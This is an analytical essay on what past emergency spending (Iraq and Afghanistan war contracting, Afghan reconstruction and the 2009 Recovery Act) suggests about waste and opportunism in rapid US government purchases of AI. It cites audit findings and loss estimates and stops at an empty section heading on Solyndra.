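# What past emergency spending predicts about waste and opportunism in rapid government AI purchases

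## Surge spending, waste and how governments are buying AI

Governments usually buy things slowly. An agency works out what it needs, invites offers, compares them, negotiates a price and checks what arrives, and a large purchase can take a year or two just to reach a signed contract. Wars, recessions and epidemics require faster buying. In what is called surge spending, legislatures vote large sums with instructions to move fast, and agencies receive more money than their staff and rules can handle. Surge spending is well documented because auditors tend to investigate the losses afterwards.

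The United States government is now buying artificial intelligence at a pace that resembles a spending surge. Civilian agencies want chatbots and document tools, the military wants self-steering drones, and all of these need computing power. Directives since 2025 have pushed agencies to adopt AI faster. Earlier surges may help predict how much of this money will be lost, but only if the comparison is careful about what counts as a loss and which safeguards the buyers dropped.

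### Waste, fraud, abuse and opportunism

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, distinguishes several kinds of loss in its auditing standards. Waste is the use of resources carelessly, extravagantly or to no purpose, and it need not break any law. GAO's *Understanding Waste in Federal Programs* (2024) gives the example of an agency that spent more than $35 million over several years on software fines and unused licences because it did not clearly know what it had already bought.

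Fraud means obtaining something of value through wilful misrepresentation. For example, a builder commits fraud by billing for one grade of steel and installing a cheaper one. *Fraud Waste and Abuse*, a guide from the US military's Joint Base San Antonio, lists substituted materials, falsified records and kickbacks among contract frauds.

Abuse is harder to define. It covers conduct that a prudent person would think improper in the circumstances, even if it isn't fraud. GAO's *Understanding Abuse of Federal Resources* gives the example of an employee whose agency lets staff commute in an official car. Taking the car on holiday is abuse, and stopping for dinner on the way home might be, depending on the agency's rules.

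Opportunism means exploiting urgency for gain, legally or illegally. The auditors' glossary does not include the term, but surge spending is hard to understand without it. Suppose a firm holds the only stock a ministry can get by Friday and charges triple the usual price. The firm has deceived nobody and may have broken no law. An auditor might later record the excess as waste, and the statistics would not show the firm's role.

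Auditors separate these categories partly because different people decide them. GAO's standards leave it to courts or other adjudicators to determine whether an act is fraud, whereas programme officials or an inspector general (an independent auditor and investigator, usually inside one agency) normally decide what counts as abuse. Figures for proven fraud therefore depend on how many cases prosecutors have had time to bring, and they can stay low for years after a programme ends. The remedies also differ, since a prosecution doesn't help an agency that can't keep track of its software. A loss rate, meaning the estimated share of a programme's money lost, is therefore of little use unless the estimators state what they counted, because a programme with almost no fraud could still spend most of its budget on equipment that never worked.

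### How a federal purchase normally runs

Most US federal purchases follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, or FAR. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Federal Procurement Process and Resources* (2023), officials decide what their agency needs, post a solicitation on a public website, collect offers from companies and evaluate them under the FAR. They then negotiate, choose a supplier, oversee the work and close out the contract.

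Each step guards against a particular kind of loss. A written requirement makes it harder to buy something nobody needs. Competition gives the buyer other prices to compare. If there is only one serious bidder, the contracting officer, the official who negotiates and signs for the government, can ask for the supplier's certified cost data and use it to negotiate. The type of contract determines who pays for unexpected costs. The supplier covers most overruns under a fixed-price contract, while the government covers them under a cost-reimbursement contract, where monitoring therefore matters far more.

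Audits come last. An agency's inspector general can examine its contracts, and GAO can examine any agency's contracts for Congress. Congress has sometimes created a special inspector general for a single effort, such as the reconstruction of Afghanistan. These audits find many problems, but they find them late. The Defense Department's inspector general reported on rushed Army contracts for Ukraine in January 2025, more than a year after the Army had awarded the newest of them.

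### What urgency removes

Agencies buying in a hurry often drop competition first. Under the FAR's clause *6.302-2 Unusual and compelling urgency*, an agency may limit the number of suppliers it approaches if delay would seriously injure the government, financially or otherwise. The agency must still ask as many suppliers as is practicable and justify its choice in writing, though the justification may follow the award if writing it first would cause unreasonable delay. The contract should last no longer than the emergency requires, and no more than a year unless the head of the agency finds exceptional circumstances. These rules may change. Edwards (2026), in *FAR Council Issues 4 Proposed Rules Under Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Initiative*, reported proposals in June to revise 19 parts of the FAR, including those on market research and emergency purchases, and the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council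 Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* covers 16 more.

Urgency can also lead governments to let suppliers start work before the two sides have agreed the price or terms. The Pentagon calls this an undefinitized contract action, and the government reimburses all allowable costs in the meantime. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Management of Undefinitized Contract Actions* (2025) examined 18 of these, worth up to $6.2 billion, that the Army awarded after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Suppliers submitted their full price proposals late on 12 of them, and the Army didn't use its power to withhold payment until the proposals arrived. On 12 of the 18, the Army also missed the 180-day deadline for settling terms after receiving a proposal.

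The inspector general concluded that suppliers in this position have little incentive to control costs or to hurry. That gives them an opportunity to exploit the government, but the audit doesn't prove that any did. The inspector general blamed the late proposals partly on unrealistic Army deadlines and on requirements that changed after the award, and the auditors didn't estimate how much money was lost. In another audit of Ukraine contracts, the DoD Inspector General (2025) found that officials had negotiated fair and reasonable prices in only 5 of 11 contract actions. The auditors didn't choose the 11 at random, so the proportion can't be applied to the other 2,963 actions in the programme.

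An agency can lose the ability to require testing without invoking an emergency or breaking a rule. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes an AI tool that the Federal Emergency Management Agency bought to help communities plan for natural disasters. Officials couldn't meet their deadlines with a new contract, so they placed an order under an existing one, whose terms gave them no way to require the supplier to test the tool after the award.

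Some agencies can avoid the FAR altogether by using other transaction agreements, US contracts that are exempt from most standard procurement rules and whose terms officials write more or less from scratch. Agencies use them to buy faster and to reach companies that won't accept government accounting requirements. According to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), the Defense Department's commitments under these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. If a company wins one competitively and its prototype succeeds, the department may give it the production work without a new competition.

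GAO warns that the agreements can reduce accountability and leave the government with less information about suppliers' costs. Military buyers seem to share the concern, since 10 of 18 weapon programmes that used the agreements for prototypes planned to return to standard contracts for production. Fast contracts don't cause every failure, though. In 2023 the Army cancelled one of the 18, an upgraded self-propelled howitzer, because its turret and gun tube could not withstand repeated firing. GAO traced the problem to immature technology, which a slower contract would not have changed.

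### How much AI the government is buying

Academics writing for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, keep a running count of federal AI contracts. The latest instalment is *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), which follows *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024). Both report obligations, which are money the government has legally committed to pay, and ceiling values, which are the most a contract could pay.

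| Review | Contract dates | Contracts collected | Obligations | Ceiling value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Oct 2016 to Jan 2022 | 472 | $261 million | $355 million |
| 2024 | Jan 2022 to Sept 2023 | 489 | $675 million | $4.6 billion |
| 2026 | Sept 2023 to Mar 2026 | 1,743 | $7.2 billion | $91.8 billion |

The Defense Department accounts for $90.7 billion, or 98.9 percent, of the 2026 ceiling value, and all other agencies together account for the remaining 1.1 percent.

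Other writers are likely to repeat the growth figures, and one of the group's own articles has the wrong starting point. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) reports that obligations rose by 966 percent, from $355 million to $7.2 billion. The $355 million is the ceiling value from the 2022 review. The correct base is the $675 million reported by Larson and colleagues, which gives a rise of 966 percent; from $355 million the rise would be over 1,900 percent. The same three authors use $675 million in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, an article for IBM.

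Even with the right base, a tenfold rise is a rough measure. The researchers searched for contracts with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the description, so they would miss a contract for target-recognition software that uses neither term. The search may also include contracts that aren't for AI. In the group's first study, Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, the three suppliers with the most contracts were AI Solutions, AI Signal Research and AI Biosciences, which suggests that some contracts may have been included because of the company's name. That study counted 663 contracts and over $1 billion in a single industry category, but the group's later articles give 472 contracts and $261 million for the same review.

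The 2026 review also covers a longer period, about 30 months compared with about 20 for the 2024 review, which Larson and colleagues describe as covering only 12. The 2024 totals also seem to include older contracts, since they show 657 at the Defense Department alone when only 489 were new across the whole government. These differences don't erase the growth, but the table does not show annual spending.

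Deltek, which sells market data to government contractors, counted $5.6 billion in AI obligations over fiscal years 2022 to 2024 (*Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024*, 2025). That is far more than Brookings found for the early part of the period, and these obligations grew by only 6 percent. Deltek's data stop in September 2024, before the present push, so they would miss any surge since then. They suggest that AI buying started from a higher base than the Brookings series implies, and that part of the tenfold rise may come from officials putting "AI" in more contract descriptions.

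The ceiling figure needs the most caution because it can far exceed what the government commits to spend. In the 2024 review, 226 contracts had a maximum of $15 million and 25 had a maximum of $30 million. Together they made up about $4.1 billion of the $4.6 billion total, but the government had not committed any money to them. The Pentagon obligated just under $2 million when it signed an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million in June 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. The Army agreed to pay Microsoft up to $21.9 billion for augmented-reality headsets, but after technical problems and a reduction in the programme's size, it had obligated about $1.4 billion by April 2025.

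Across the 2026 review, obligations come to about 8 percent of ceiling value. The other 92 percent may never be spent, but it still matters because officials can often place orders under an existing contract far faster than they could run a new purchase. The $7.2 billion over 30 months is a little under $3 billion a year, while federal contract commitments in fiscal year 2025 came to about $793 billion, according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025 (interactive dashboard)* (2026). Labelled AI contracts are a fraction of one percent of that. If this is a surge, it is because the money has grown so fast relative to the number of people who know how to buy AI.

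### Models, machines and computing power

"AI spending" lumps together three purchases that can go wrong in quite different ways.

Agencies mostly buy access to models and software as a service, paying by subscription or by use while the supplier keeps updating the product. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates deals for the whole government, has arranged discounted, usage-based access to ChatGPT. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed other transaction agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a $200 million ceiling. The likely losses here are unused licences, tools that don't do the job, and vendor lock-in, where switching suppliers becomes slow or expensive. A GSA official warned against committing to the AI equivalent of AltaVista, a search engine displaced by Google. But an agency that discovers a problem early can often stop paying.

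Autonomous hardware means drones, boats and other machines that carry out part of a mission without a person steering. The Pentagon asked for a large expansion of it in its 2027 budget request. The government owns these machines, so it has to test, store and repair them and train people to use them. Any design flaw that testing misses will be in every unit built.

Computing capacity means data centres, the chips inside them and the electricity to run them. Buyers commit the money early and the asset is tied to one place for years, so the main danger is building too much, or the wrong thing, based on a forecast. Denford and colleagues write that they cannot deduce how much federal money goes towards building data centres, so the Brookings count is little help here.

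Some features of AI buying already look worrying. Officials at all five agencies GAO studied said they had too little access to technical experts, and four of the agencies were not systematically recording lessons from their AI purchases. The Brookings data are more reassuring. They show that open competition is by far the most common way of awarding AI contracts and that fixed prices are becoming more common, although contracts priced order by order still account for most of the ceiling value.

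Finding out which features of emergency spending cause losses requires comparing surges that went well with surges that went badly, since a feature common to both can't by itself explain the losses. Speed is an obvious possible cause, but so are missing competition, vague requirements, prices settled after the work has started, and too few people checking. Which of these caused the losses in past surges, and how many are present in the government's AI buying?

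## War contracting in Iraq and Afghanistan

Auditors have studied spending on the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan more closely than most spending surges. Between 2002 and 2011 US agencies spent about $206 billion on contracts and grants carried out in the two countries. The money paid for meals, fuel, guards and interpreters for US forces, and for roads, clinics, prisons and police training for Iraqis and Afghans. In 2010 more than 260,000 contractor employees worked in the two countries, outnumbering the US troops and federal civilians there.

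In 2008 Congress set up the Commission on Wartime Contracting, a temporary bipartisan panel, to examine contracts in both countries. *Transforming Wartime Contracting* (2011) presents its conclusions. The same law created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which audited only the rebuilding of Afghanistan but could trace the spending through every agency involved. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) summarizes 17 years of that work. Both bodies estimated the losses, and both estimates are easy to misuse.

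### Two estimates of the loss

The Commission on Wartime Contracting estimated that waste and fraud consumed $31 billion to $60 billion, or 15 to 29 percent of the $206 billion spending total, part of which was a projection to the end of fiscal year 2011. It judged that waste took 10 to 20 percent of the total ($20.6 billion to $41.2 billion) and fraud another 5 to 9 percent ($10.3 billion to $18.5 billion).

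The estimate therefore depends on the percentages, which the commissioners chose by judgement. They acknowledged that no accepted method exists for measuring waste. They drew on 25 hearings, 15 trips to the war zones, hundreds of interviews and hundreds of audit reports. This evidence is extensive, but it isn't a random sample of contracts, and auditors tend to look where they already suspect trouble. The commissioners noted that their range for fraud fits the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' figure of 7 percent of commercial revenue, but this is a loose check because that figure describes ordinary business. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out projects that would fail after the Americans handed them over, which the commissioners thought could cost more than all the waste they had counted.

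One part of the estimate has a firmer basis because it compares costs with and without competition, which almost nothing else in the wartime audits does. In December 2001, a single company, Kellogg Brown and Root (KBR), won the Army's main logistics contract in a competition. The contract then ran for almost a decade and grew to more than $36 billion without any competition for individual orders. When the Army finally made companies compete for orders in Afghanistan, it recorded a 9 percent fall in operating costs. The Commission applied that 9 percent to everything the Army had committed under the old contract and estimated $3.3 billion of waste. This assumes that competition would have saved as much in the first years in Iraq, when it would have been harder to organise.

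SIGAR instead added up individual cases. It reviewed 793 of its own audits and other reports and 659 closed investigations, applied GAO's definitions of waste, fraud and abuse, and recorded a minimum and maximum sum for each case. It found 1,327 instances worth $26.0 billion to $29.2 billion. Fraud accounted for 118 instances and $594 million, about 2 percent of the money, and abuse for 49 instances and $1.3 billion, about 4 percent. The remaining 1,160 instances were waste.

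| | Contracts in Iraq and Afghanistan | Rebuilding of Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|
| Money covered | $206 billion spent | $148.2 billion appropriated |
| Fiscal years | 2002 to 2011 | 2002 to 2025 |
| Method | Percentages chosen by judgement | Sum of individual cases |
| Total loss | $31 billion to $60 billion | $26.0 billion to $29.2 billion |
| Waste | $20.6 billion to $41.2 billion | About $24 billion to $27 billion |
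| Fraud | $10.3 billion to $18.5 billion | $594 million |
| Abuse | No separate figure | $1.3 billion |

The two totals overlap, so adding them together would count some spending twice. For example, a 2009 contract to build an Afghan police station falls within both. The commissioners also used SIGAR's audits as evidence. Other spending falls within only one total. Meals for US troops in Iraq count only towards the $206 billion, and anything spent on rebuilding Afghanistan after 2011 counts only towards the $148.2 billion.

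The fraud figures differ so much because the $594 million is only the fraud that investigators identified, while the Commission's range is a guess at all fraud, including what nobody caught. Wartime fraud is hard to prove. By June 2011, a task force of nine US investigative agencies had closed 332 wartime contracting cases, and the Justice Department had charged only 150 people and companies. Fraud in Afghanistan therefore probably made up well over 2 percent of the losses, but neither report shows how much more.

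Dividing SIGAR's total by the money Congress appropriated gives 18 to 20 percent, but this isn't a proper loss rate. Auditors never examined much of the spending, so the total leaves out any losses there. It also includes the full cost of programmes that SIGAR judged to have failed. Two of them, $7.3 billion to fight the drug trade and $4.7 billion to stabilise areas after US and Afghan forces had cleared them of insurgents, make up almost half of SIGAR's lower total. The percentage would be much smaller if those programmes were judged to have done some good.

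### When spending became the goal

Congress appropriated about $58 billion for rebuilding Afghanistan in fiscal years 2009 to 2012, nearly 40 percent of the money for the entire effort. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) concluded that agencies running the stabilisation programmes spent too much, too fast, in a country that couldn't absorb it, and that officials often measured success by the amount spent. Military commanders had their own fund for small local projects. After the Pentagon began describing money as a weapons system in 2009, their superiors often judged them by how much of the fund they spent.

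The Commission on Wartime Contracting described how pressure to spend quickly affected a farm programme in Afghanistan. In 2009 USAID, the US foreign aid agency, began a $60 million scheme that gave farmers in the drought-hit north vouchers for wheat seed and fertiliser. Under pressure to spend $1 million a day in a dozen or so important districts, it turned the scheme within weeks into a $360 million programme in the south and east. The programme paid villagers for work they had previously done for nothing, and people resold some of the supplies in Pakistan.

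Officials were also reluctant to cancel projects that Congress had already funded. In 2010 the Pentagon planned a command centre in Helmand province for the troop surge. The general in charge of the surge there asked his superiors not to build it because he already had what he needed. A more senior general refused, saying it would be imprudent to cancel a project Congress had funded. SIGAR's *$36 Million Command and Control Facility at Camp Leatherneck, Afghanistan* (2015) reports that the 64,000-square-foot building was nearly complete about seven months after the surge ended and was never used.

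### Too few people to check

According to the Commission, the number of federal contract specialists rose by only 3 percent between 1992 and 2009, while contracting grew enormously. That figure covers all agencies and starts a decade before the wars, so it doesn't measure how many specialists worked on war contracts, but it suggests that agencies had few people to spare when the wars began. The agency that audits Pentagon contractors fell so far behind that the commissioners expected its backlog of unaudited costs to pass $1 trillion in 2016.

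Understaffed agencies struggled to settle prices. In March 2003 the Army Corps of Engineers told KBR to start importing fuel into Iraq before the two had agreed on terms, under orders worth up to $2.5 billion. On all ten orders, KBR had incurred almost all its costs before the two sides reached agreement. Auditors questioned $221 million of the fuel costs, but the Pentagon paid nearly all of it because KBR had already spent the money. On KBR's logistics contract, the auditors recommended withholding 15 percent of the value of orders that had no final terms. The contracting officer agreed, but more senior officials overruled the decision. Two decades later, Army buyers were still failing to use their power to withhold payment on the Ukraine contracts.

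Sometimes officials treated a purchase as competitive when it wasn't. From 2004 the Pentagon's supply agency awarded one company four contracts worth $2.7 billion to deliver fuel in Iraq. Only that company could do the job, but contracting officers recorded adequate price competition, so they didn't have to ask for certified cost data. The agency paid about $200 million more than a cost analysis could justify.

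Vendors could also exploit urgency without misleading anyone. US units across Afghanistan leased about 3,000 four-wheel-drive vehicles for $119 million a year, roughly $40,000 each. At those rates the owners could recover almost 80 percent of a vehicle's purchase price in the first year. In 2010 the military learned from the General Services Administration that it could lease and maintain 1,000 vehicles for about $19 million, less than half the price per vehicle. A financial control made the waste worse. Commanders would have preferred to buy the vehicles, but the law allows only procurement money for purchases, and they had only operating money, which could pay for leases.

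Agencies that lacked staff hired contractors to supervise other contractors, which the Commission considered especially risky because of conflicts of interest. The State Department hired a local company, Basirat, to advise on the design and check the quality of a $24 million prison renovation in Afghanistan. Basirat was also the main contractor on seven Afghan police buildings for the Army Corps of Engineers, and auditors found defects in those buildings that would cost up to $1 million to fix. The State Department ordered both the builder and Basirat to stop work on the prison when the renovation was two-thirds finished.

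Contractors also saw problems that did not reach officials who might have acted. At one base in Iraq, KBR's mechanics were busy for only 10 to 15 percent of the time the Army paid for. KBR told only junior officials, who did nothing. In Afghanistan, USAID paid the consultancy BearingPoint, and later Deloitte, to help the central bank supervise private banks. USAID believes the advisers had several warnings of fraud at Kabul Bank, the country's largest, including death threats against them, but its own staff learned of the crisis from the *Washington Post*.

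### From purchase to scrapyard: the G222

These failures combined in the Pentagon's purchase of 20 second-hand Italian transport planes for the Afghan air force. SIGAR's *G222 Aircraft Program in Afghanistan* (2021) covers the purchase from start to finish.

In November 2006, US air commanders in the region began drawing up requirements for a medium-sized transport plane. The plane selected was the G222, which the Italian air force had retired and the manufacturer, Alenia, offered to refurbish. The US Air Force had retired its own small fleet of nearly identical planes in 1999, partly because spare parts and maintenance cost too much.

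In November 2007, well before the contract, a senior contracting official warned that 24 of the 27 planes on offer had been grounded for one to five years and that Alenia had no usable spare parts. The next spring, Air Force engineers inspected the planes, which had stood outdoors near the sea in Italy. The engineers found damp damage on nearly all of them and advised against buying three, but the Air Force bought all three anyway. Alenia showed officials warehouses that it said were full of parts, and nobody checked what was in them.

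The money for the planes was due to expire on September 30, 2008. Alenia's proposal was about $100 million over budget, so officials reduced the requirement. Alenia then couldn't justify its costs in time for a standard contract. In September the Air Force waived competition and gave Alenia a letter contract, which allows work to start before the price is final. Nobody had planned how to maintain the planes or worked out what maintenance would cost. One officer involved recalled that the team took many details "on faith".

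The first planes reached Kabul more than a year later. Afghanistan is mountainous, but the planes performed poorly at high altitude and couldn't maintain altitude on one engine. Investigators counted eight engine shutdowns between March and December 2011. From January to September 2012 the fleet flew 234 of the 4,500 hours the contract required, and mechanics had stripped six of the 16 planes in Kabul for parts to keep others flying. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Critical Information Needed To Determine the Cost and Availability* (2013), the Pentagon had obligated about $486 million under two contracts by January 2013, and spare parts might cost another $200 million.

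The Air Force let the contract end in March 2013. In 2014 an Afghan company bought the 16 planes in Kabul as scrap for $40,257. SIGAR put the programme's full cost at no less than $549 million.

An Air Force general who had commanded the office that handled the purchase retired in June 2009 and joined Alenia, where a year later he was responsible for the same contract. The Air Force's inspector general found that he had unwittingly broken a two-year ban on representing the company to the government, and he received a verbal reprimand. In 2020 the Justice Department declined to prosecute him or Alenia. It reasoned that convictions for this kind of conflict of interest are almost unheard of, and that a case against Alenia would be hard to win because the government had accepted the planes.

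The Pentagon disputes part of this account. It says that it skipped competition because the Afghans urgently needed planes, and that the expiring money affected only the decision to go without a cost justification. SIGAR agrees that the need was urgent but cites emails and interviews in which officials gave the deadline as their reason. The timing supports SIGAR's account. Almost two years passed between the first requirements and the contract, and by then officials had known about the missing spare parts for ten months. Checking the warehouses for a few more weeks would have added little to the year it took to deliver the first plane, but it would have run past the September 30 deadline.

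### Projects nobody could maintain

Even a well-built project can become waste if its owners can't run it. In Iraq, US contractors built a $277 million water plant at Nassiriya without a reliable power supply, and only 14 percent of the people it served used it as their main source of drinking water. In 2007, after repeated contract failures, the United States handed Iraq a half-built $40 million prison at Khan Bani Sa'ad, even though Iraq's justice ministry had already made clear that it wouldn't finish, occupy or guard it. In Afghanistan, auditors found a $335 million power station running at less than 1 percent of capacity.

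The Commission on Wartime Contracting faulted officials for not asking whether the host country wanted a project, could afford it or had people to run it. Speed made those questions easier to skip, because officials often chose projects for their immediate military or political effect. Military equipment had the same problem. In fiscal year 2020 the Pentagon set aside over $700 million for contractors to maintain Afghan military aircraft, and SIGAR reported that US advisers didn't believe the Afghan air forces could keep flying without them. The contractors left with the US withdrawal in 2021, and the Afghan security forces collapsed that August.

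Civilian projects have lasted better than these examples suggest. In late 2024 SIGAR inspected 90 US-funded roads, schools, hospitals and other civilian facilities that had cost at least $1.4 billion. It found 78 in use as intended and five out of operation, and 61 showed signs of maintenance since the Taliban took over. The 90 account for about a fifth of US spending on civilian infrastructure. An earlier SIGAR review found worse results, with $2.4 billion wasted out of $7.8 billion spent on buildings and other assets, many of which were abandoned, run-down or destroyed. Auditors can't tell how well the $11.5 billion of bases and other military buildings have lasted, because they couldn't inspect any after 2021.

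### When the auditors arrived

Money for rebuilding Afghanistan began to flow in 2002, but Congress did not create the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) until January 2008. SIGAR's quarterly reports to Congress began that October, and its audits followed in 2009. Before then, each agency's inspector general could examine only its own department's spending. According to the Commission on Wartime Contracting, fraud was especially common at the start of both wars, when oversight was weak. The Commission recommended a small permanent inspector general for such operations that could expand as soon as a crisis began. SIGAR was temporary and closed in January 2026.

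Late oversight can't explain all the losses, since the biggest appropriations came after SIGAR had started work. The timing of audits within each project also mattered. In June 2013 auditors warned that Afghan special forces didn't have the crews to fly or maintain 48 new aircraft, part of a $772 million programme. The Pentagon replied that it had already awarded the contracts and would go ahead. Three months later the auditors reported that the Pentagon's $4.7 billion construction plan included larger buildings than the Afghan forces needed. Those buildings were still at the planning stage and could be changed at little cost, so the Pentagon cut the plan and saved an estimated $600 million.

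Agencies also ignored findings they had time to act on. In 2011 SIGAR reported that Afghan police personnel and pay records were unreliable, and in 2015 it found that salaries were going to employees who didn't exist. The Pentagon spent $64 million on a new payroll system that didn't work as intended and went on to make at least $232 million in improper payments. By its own estimate, SIGAR's work saved $4.6 billion, including money the government hasn't yet recovered. Even half of that would exceed the roughly $0.8 billion the government spent on SIGAR and the inspectors general at the State Department and USAID combined.

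### Was haste to blame?

Many people who worked on Afghanistan would say that procurement made little difference to the outcome. Several former senior officials told SIGAR that the United States could never have built a stable democracy there, whatever it spent. SIGAR largely agrees, and warns future governments against assuming that better methods can rescue a mission based on a wrong premise. If they are right, slower and more careful contracts would still have paid for a failure. The almost $12 billion that SIGAR counted as wasted on drug control and stabilisation fits this view, since more competition among suppliers would hardly have ended the opium trade.

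War also raised costs directly, in ways few other government programmes face. Auditors estimated that unplanned security added about 25 percent to costs, and fighting kept inspectors away from building sites. Afghan subcontractors paid insurgents not to attack them, and experts told the Commission that extortion from US-funded construction and transport was the insurgency's second-largest source of income, after drugs.

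Some of the losses, however, had little to do with the fighting or the mission. Air Force staff in Ohio and Georgia handled the G222 contract, and the parts that nobody counted were in Italy. The Pentagon's supply agency could have asked for cost data on its fuel contracts despite the insurgency. Some urgent purchases in these wars worked, such as armoured vehicles for Iraq, so haste in wartime doesn't always lead to waste.

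SIGAR names pressure to spend quickly as one cause of failure because it increased corruption and made programmes less effective. But neither SIGAR nor the Commission estimated how much of the loss came from haste and how much from the war. The 15 to 29 percent range combines the two, so it is a poor forecast for a rushed purchase in peacetime. The Army saved 9 percent by making companies compete for logistics orders. That saving is a better guide to what a lack of competition can cost, though it comes from a single contract. Separating the effects of haste from those of war requires a case in which a government spent just as urgently at home.

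## The 2009 Recovery Act: fast money with controls from the start

The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act comes close to being that case. Congress passed it in February 2009, during a deep recession, to protect jobs and keep state and local governments from cutting services. By October 2013 the government had provided about $812 billion under the Act, according to GAO's *Recovery Act* (2014). That is more than five times what Congress appropriated for rebuilding Afghanistan over two decades. The money went out as tax cuts, benefits, grants, contracts and loans. President Obama wanted agencies to spend 70 percent of it by the end of September 2010, which gave them about 19 months.

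Many people expected heavy fraud. Earl Devaney, the inspector general who led oversight of the Act, later said that fraud had taken less than 1 percent of the money, compared with the usual 5 to 7 percent on large government programmes. Fine quotes the figure approvingly in *Fighting fraud, waste, and abuse*, but he served under Devaney on the Act's oversight board, so he is not a neutral source. If Devaney was right, a government can spend quickly without losing much to fraud.

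### Controls written into the law

The Recovery Act provided the money and created a watchdog for it in the same law, whereas in Afghanistan the special inspector general came six years after the money. The Recovery Accountability and Transparency Board (the Recovery Board) consisted of 12 inspectors general under a full-time chair, with a staff of about 35. It could audit spending, issue subpoenas, hold public hearings and check whether agencies had enough qualified staff to manage their contracts and grants. Congress gave it $84 million, or about a cent for every $100 provided under the Act.

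Congress also required GAO to review every two months how selected states used the money. The White House budget office told agencies to report their spending weekly and to give Recovery Act projects a separate accounting code. A small office reporting to the president and vice president pressed agencies to solve problems. Its former head told GAO that senior officials cooperated because they knew they would otherwise have to explain themselves to the White House.

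Recipients of contracts, grants and loans had to report every quarter how much they had received, what they had spent it on and how many jobs it had supported. The Board published the reports on a website where anyone could look up projects by ZIP code. In the first round, recipients failed to file 4,359 reports. The Board published the offenders' names on what it called the Wall of Shame, and in April 2010 Obama told agencies to cancel awards and reclaim money where they legally could. By the last quarter of 2011, only 418 reports were missing and recipients had filed more than 171,000, according to the Recovery Board's *Recovery Blog* (2012). Even among the reports that were filed, GAO's early reviews found discrepancies in how recipients counted jobs.

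Some controls lagged behind the spending. The Department of Transportation had to clarify one rule for states seven times in the first year, because it took effect before officials had properly defined its terms. State and local governments had few people to spare for oversight. In March, PBS's *Concerns Emerge on Prevention of Stimulus Fraud* (2009) reported Devaney's warning that federal agencies might struggle to hire enough contract staff. The Board's analysis centre opened in October 2009, after states and localities had spent about $53 billion.

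### How analysts traced a suspicious recipient

The Board's analysis centre, the Recovery Operations Center, combined 27 government and commercial datasets. Its analysts searched them for warning signs such as criminal convictions, lawsuits, unpaid taxes, bankruptcies and past bans on federal contracting, as Devaney (2011) told Congress. When they found one, they examined the award in detail and sent a report to the relevant inspector general. The Board also gave some agencies access to its analysis tools so they could assess applicants before making an award.

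GAO's *Federal Spending Accountability* (2015) describes a case in which a federal agency asked the centre about a company that owed the government money. The analysts found that the company had received a $6.4 million Recovery Act award, although it had never won a federal award before and wasn't in the government's register of award recipients. A news article revealed that the company was a joint venture between another firm and an individual. Prosecutors had indicted four of that firm's employees for fraud in 2006, and the government had barred three of them from federal contracts.

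The analysts then found that the individual was the registered agent (the official contact for legal papers) of 42 companies with vague names in a variety of industries. Fifteen used the individual's home address in Florida, and the other 27 shared the original company's address in Gary, Indiana. When the analysts mapped that address, they found a vacant lot in an industrial area.

The centre could connect facts that no single official would have seen together, but it did so after an agency had made the award. A simple check of the register beforehand would have raised questions. GAO doesn't report what happened to the $6.4 million. The analysts also found more than 400 recipients whose earlier government contracts had ended for failure to perform. Most had wrongly certified that this had never happened, and the agencies had funded them anyway.

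### Where the low fraud figure comes from

Officials measured fraud under the Act in different ways. In September 2010 the White House (2010) announced that investigators had active fraud cases on fewer than 0.2 percent of reported awards. That percentage doesn't measure the amount lost. Devaney later said that contracts worth $2 million, out of 270,000 awards, had led to fraud convictions, according to the technology news site CIOL. By February 2012 the Recovery Board was linking $9.1 million of losses to 351 convictions, many of them for Social Security fraud. Seven months later it put the loss at $11.1 million, with 598 convictions and judgments.

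The Board was tracking $276 billion of contracts, grants and loans, so $11.1 million is about 0.004 percent. Devaney's "less than 1 percent" can't have come from that amount, because 1 percent of $276 billion would be nearly $2.8 billion, about 250 times as much. His figure is best read as an experienced investigator's judgement. The benchmark of 5 to 7 percent isn't much firmer, and it resembles the rule of thumb that the wartime commissioners borrowed from commercial business.

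Like the fraud total for Afghanistan, the $11.1 million is a minimum, because the inspectors general had more than 1,900 investigations open when the Board published it. USA Today's *Five years since stimulus* reported that more than 1,550 criminal investigations were still active after agencies had spent 97 percent of the money. By then investigators had recovered $57 million.

Even so, a rough comparison with Afghanistan favours the Recovery Act. Investigators there identified fraud equal to about 0.4 percent of the money Congress appropriated. The same share of $276 billion would be about $1.1 billion of fraud under the Recovery Act, a hundred times the Board's 2012 total. The Afghan figure reflects 17 years of work and the Recovery Act figure less than four, so later convictions would have narrowed the gap, but they are unlikely to have closed it.

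None of these figures includes waste. The Energy Department received more than $35 billion under the Act. Its inspector general, Gregory Friedman, wrote on the Recovery Board's blog that work under a $5 billion programme to insulate and repair homes was often of poor quality. He said the need to move money quickly had strained the department's resources and led to notable successes and failures. The Washington Times (2010) reported that the first 50 or so audits by the Department of Housing and Urban Development's inspector general found several local housing authorities that weren't equipped to manage their grants.

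It is harder to establish how much of the Act's spending achieved its purpose. Agencies had to submit plans for measuring results, but GAO found that the plans varied so much in detail that it was difficult to tell whether some agencies were making progress. Without that information, nobody can calculate a waste rate to compare with the fraud figure.

### Solyndra

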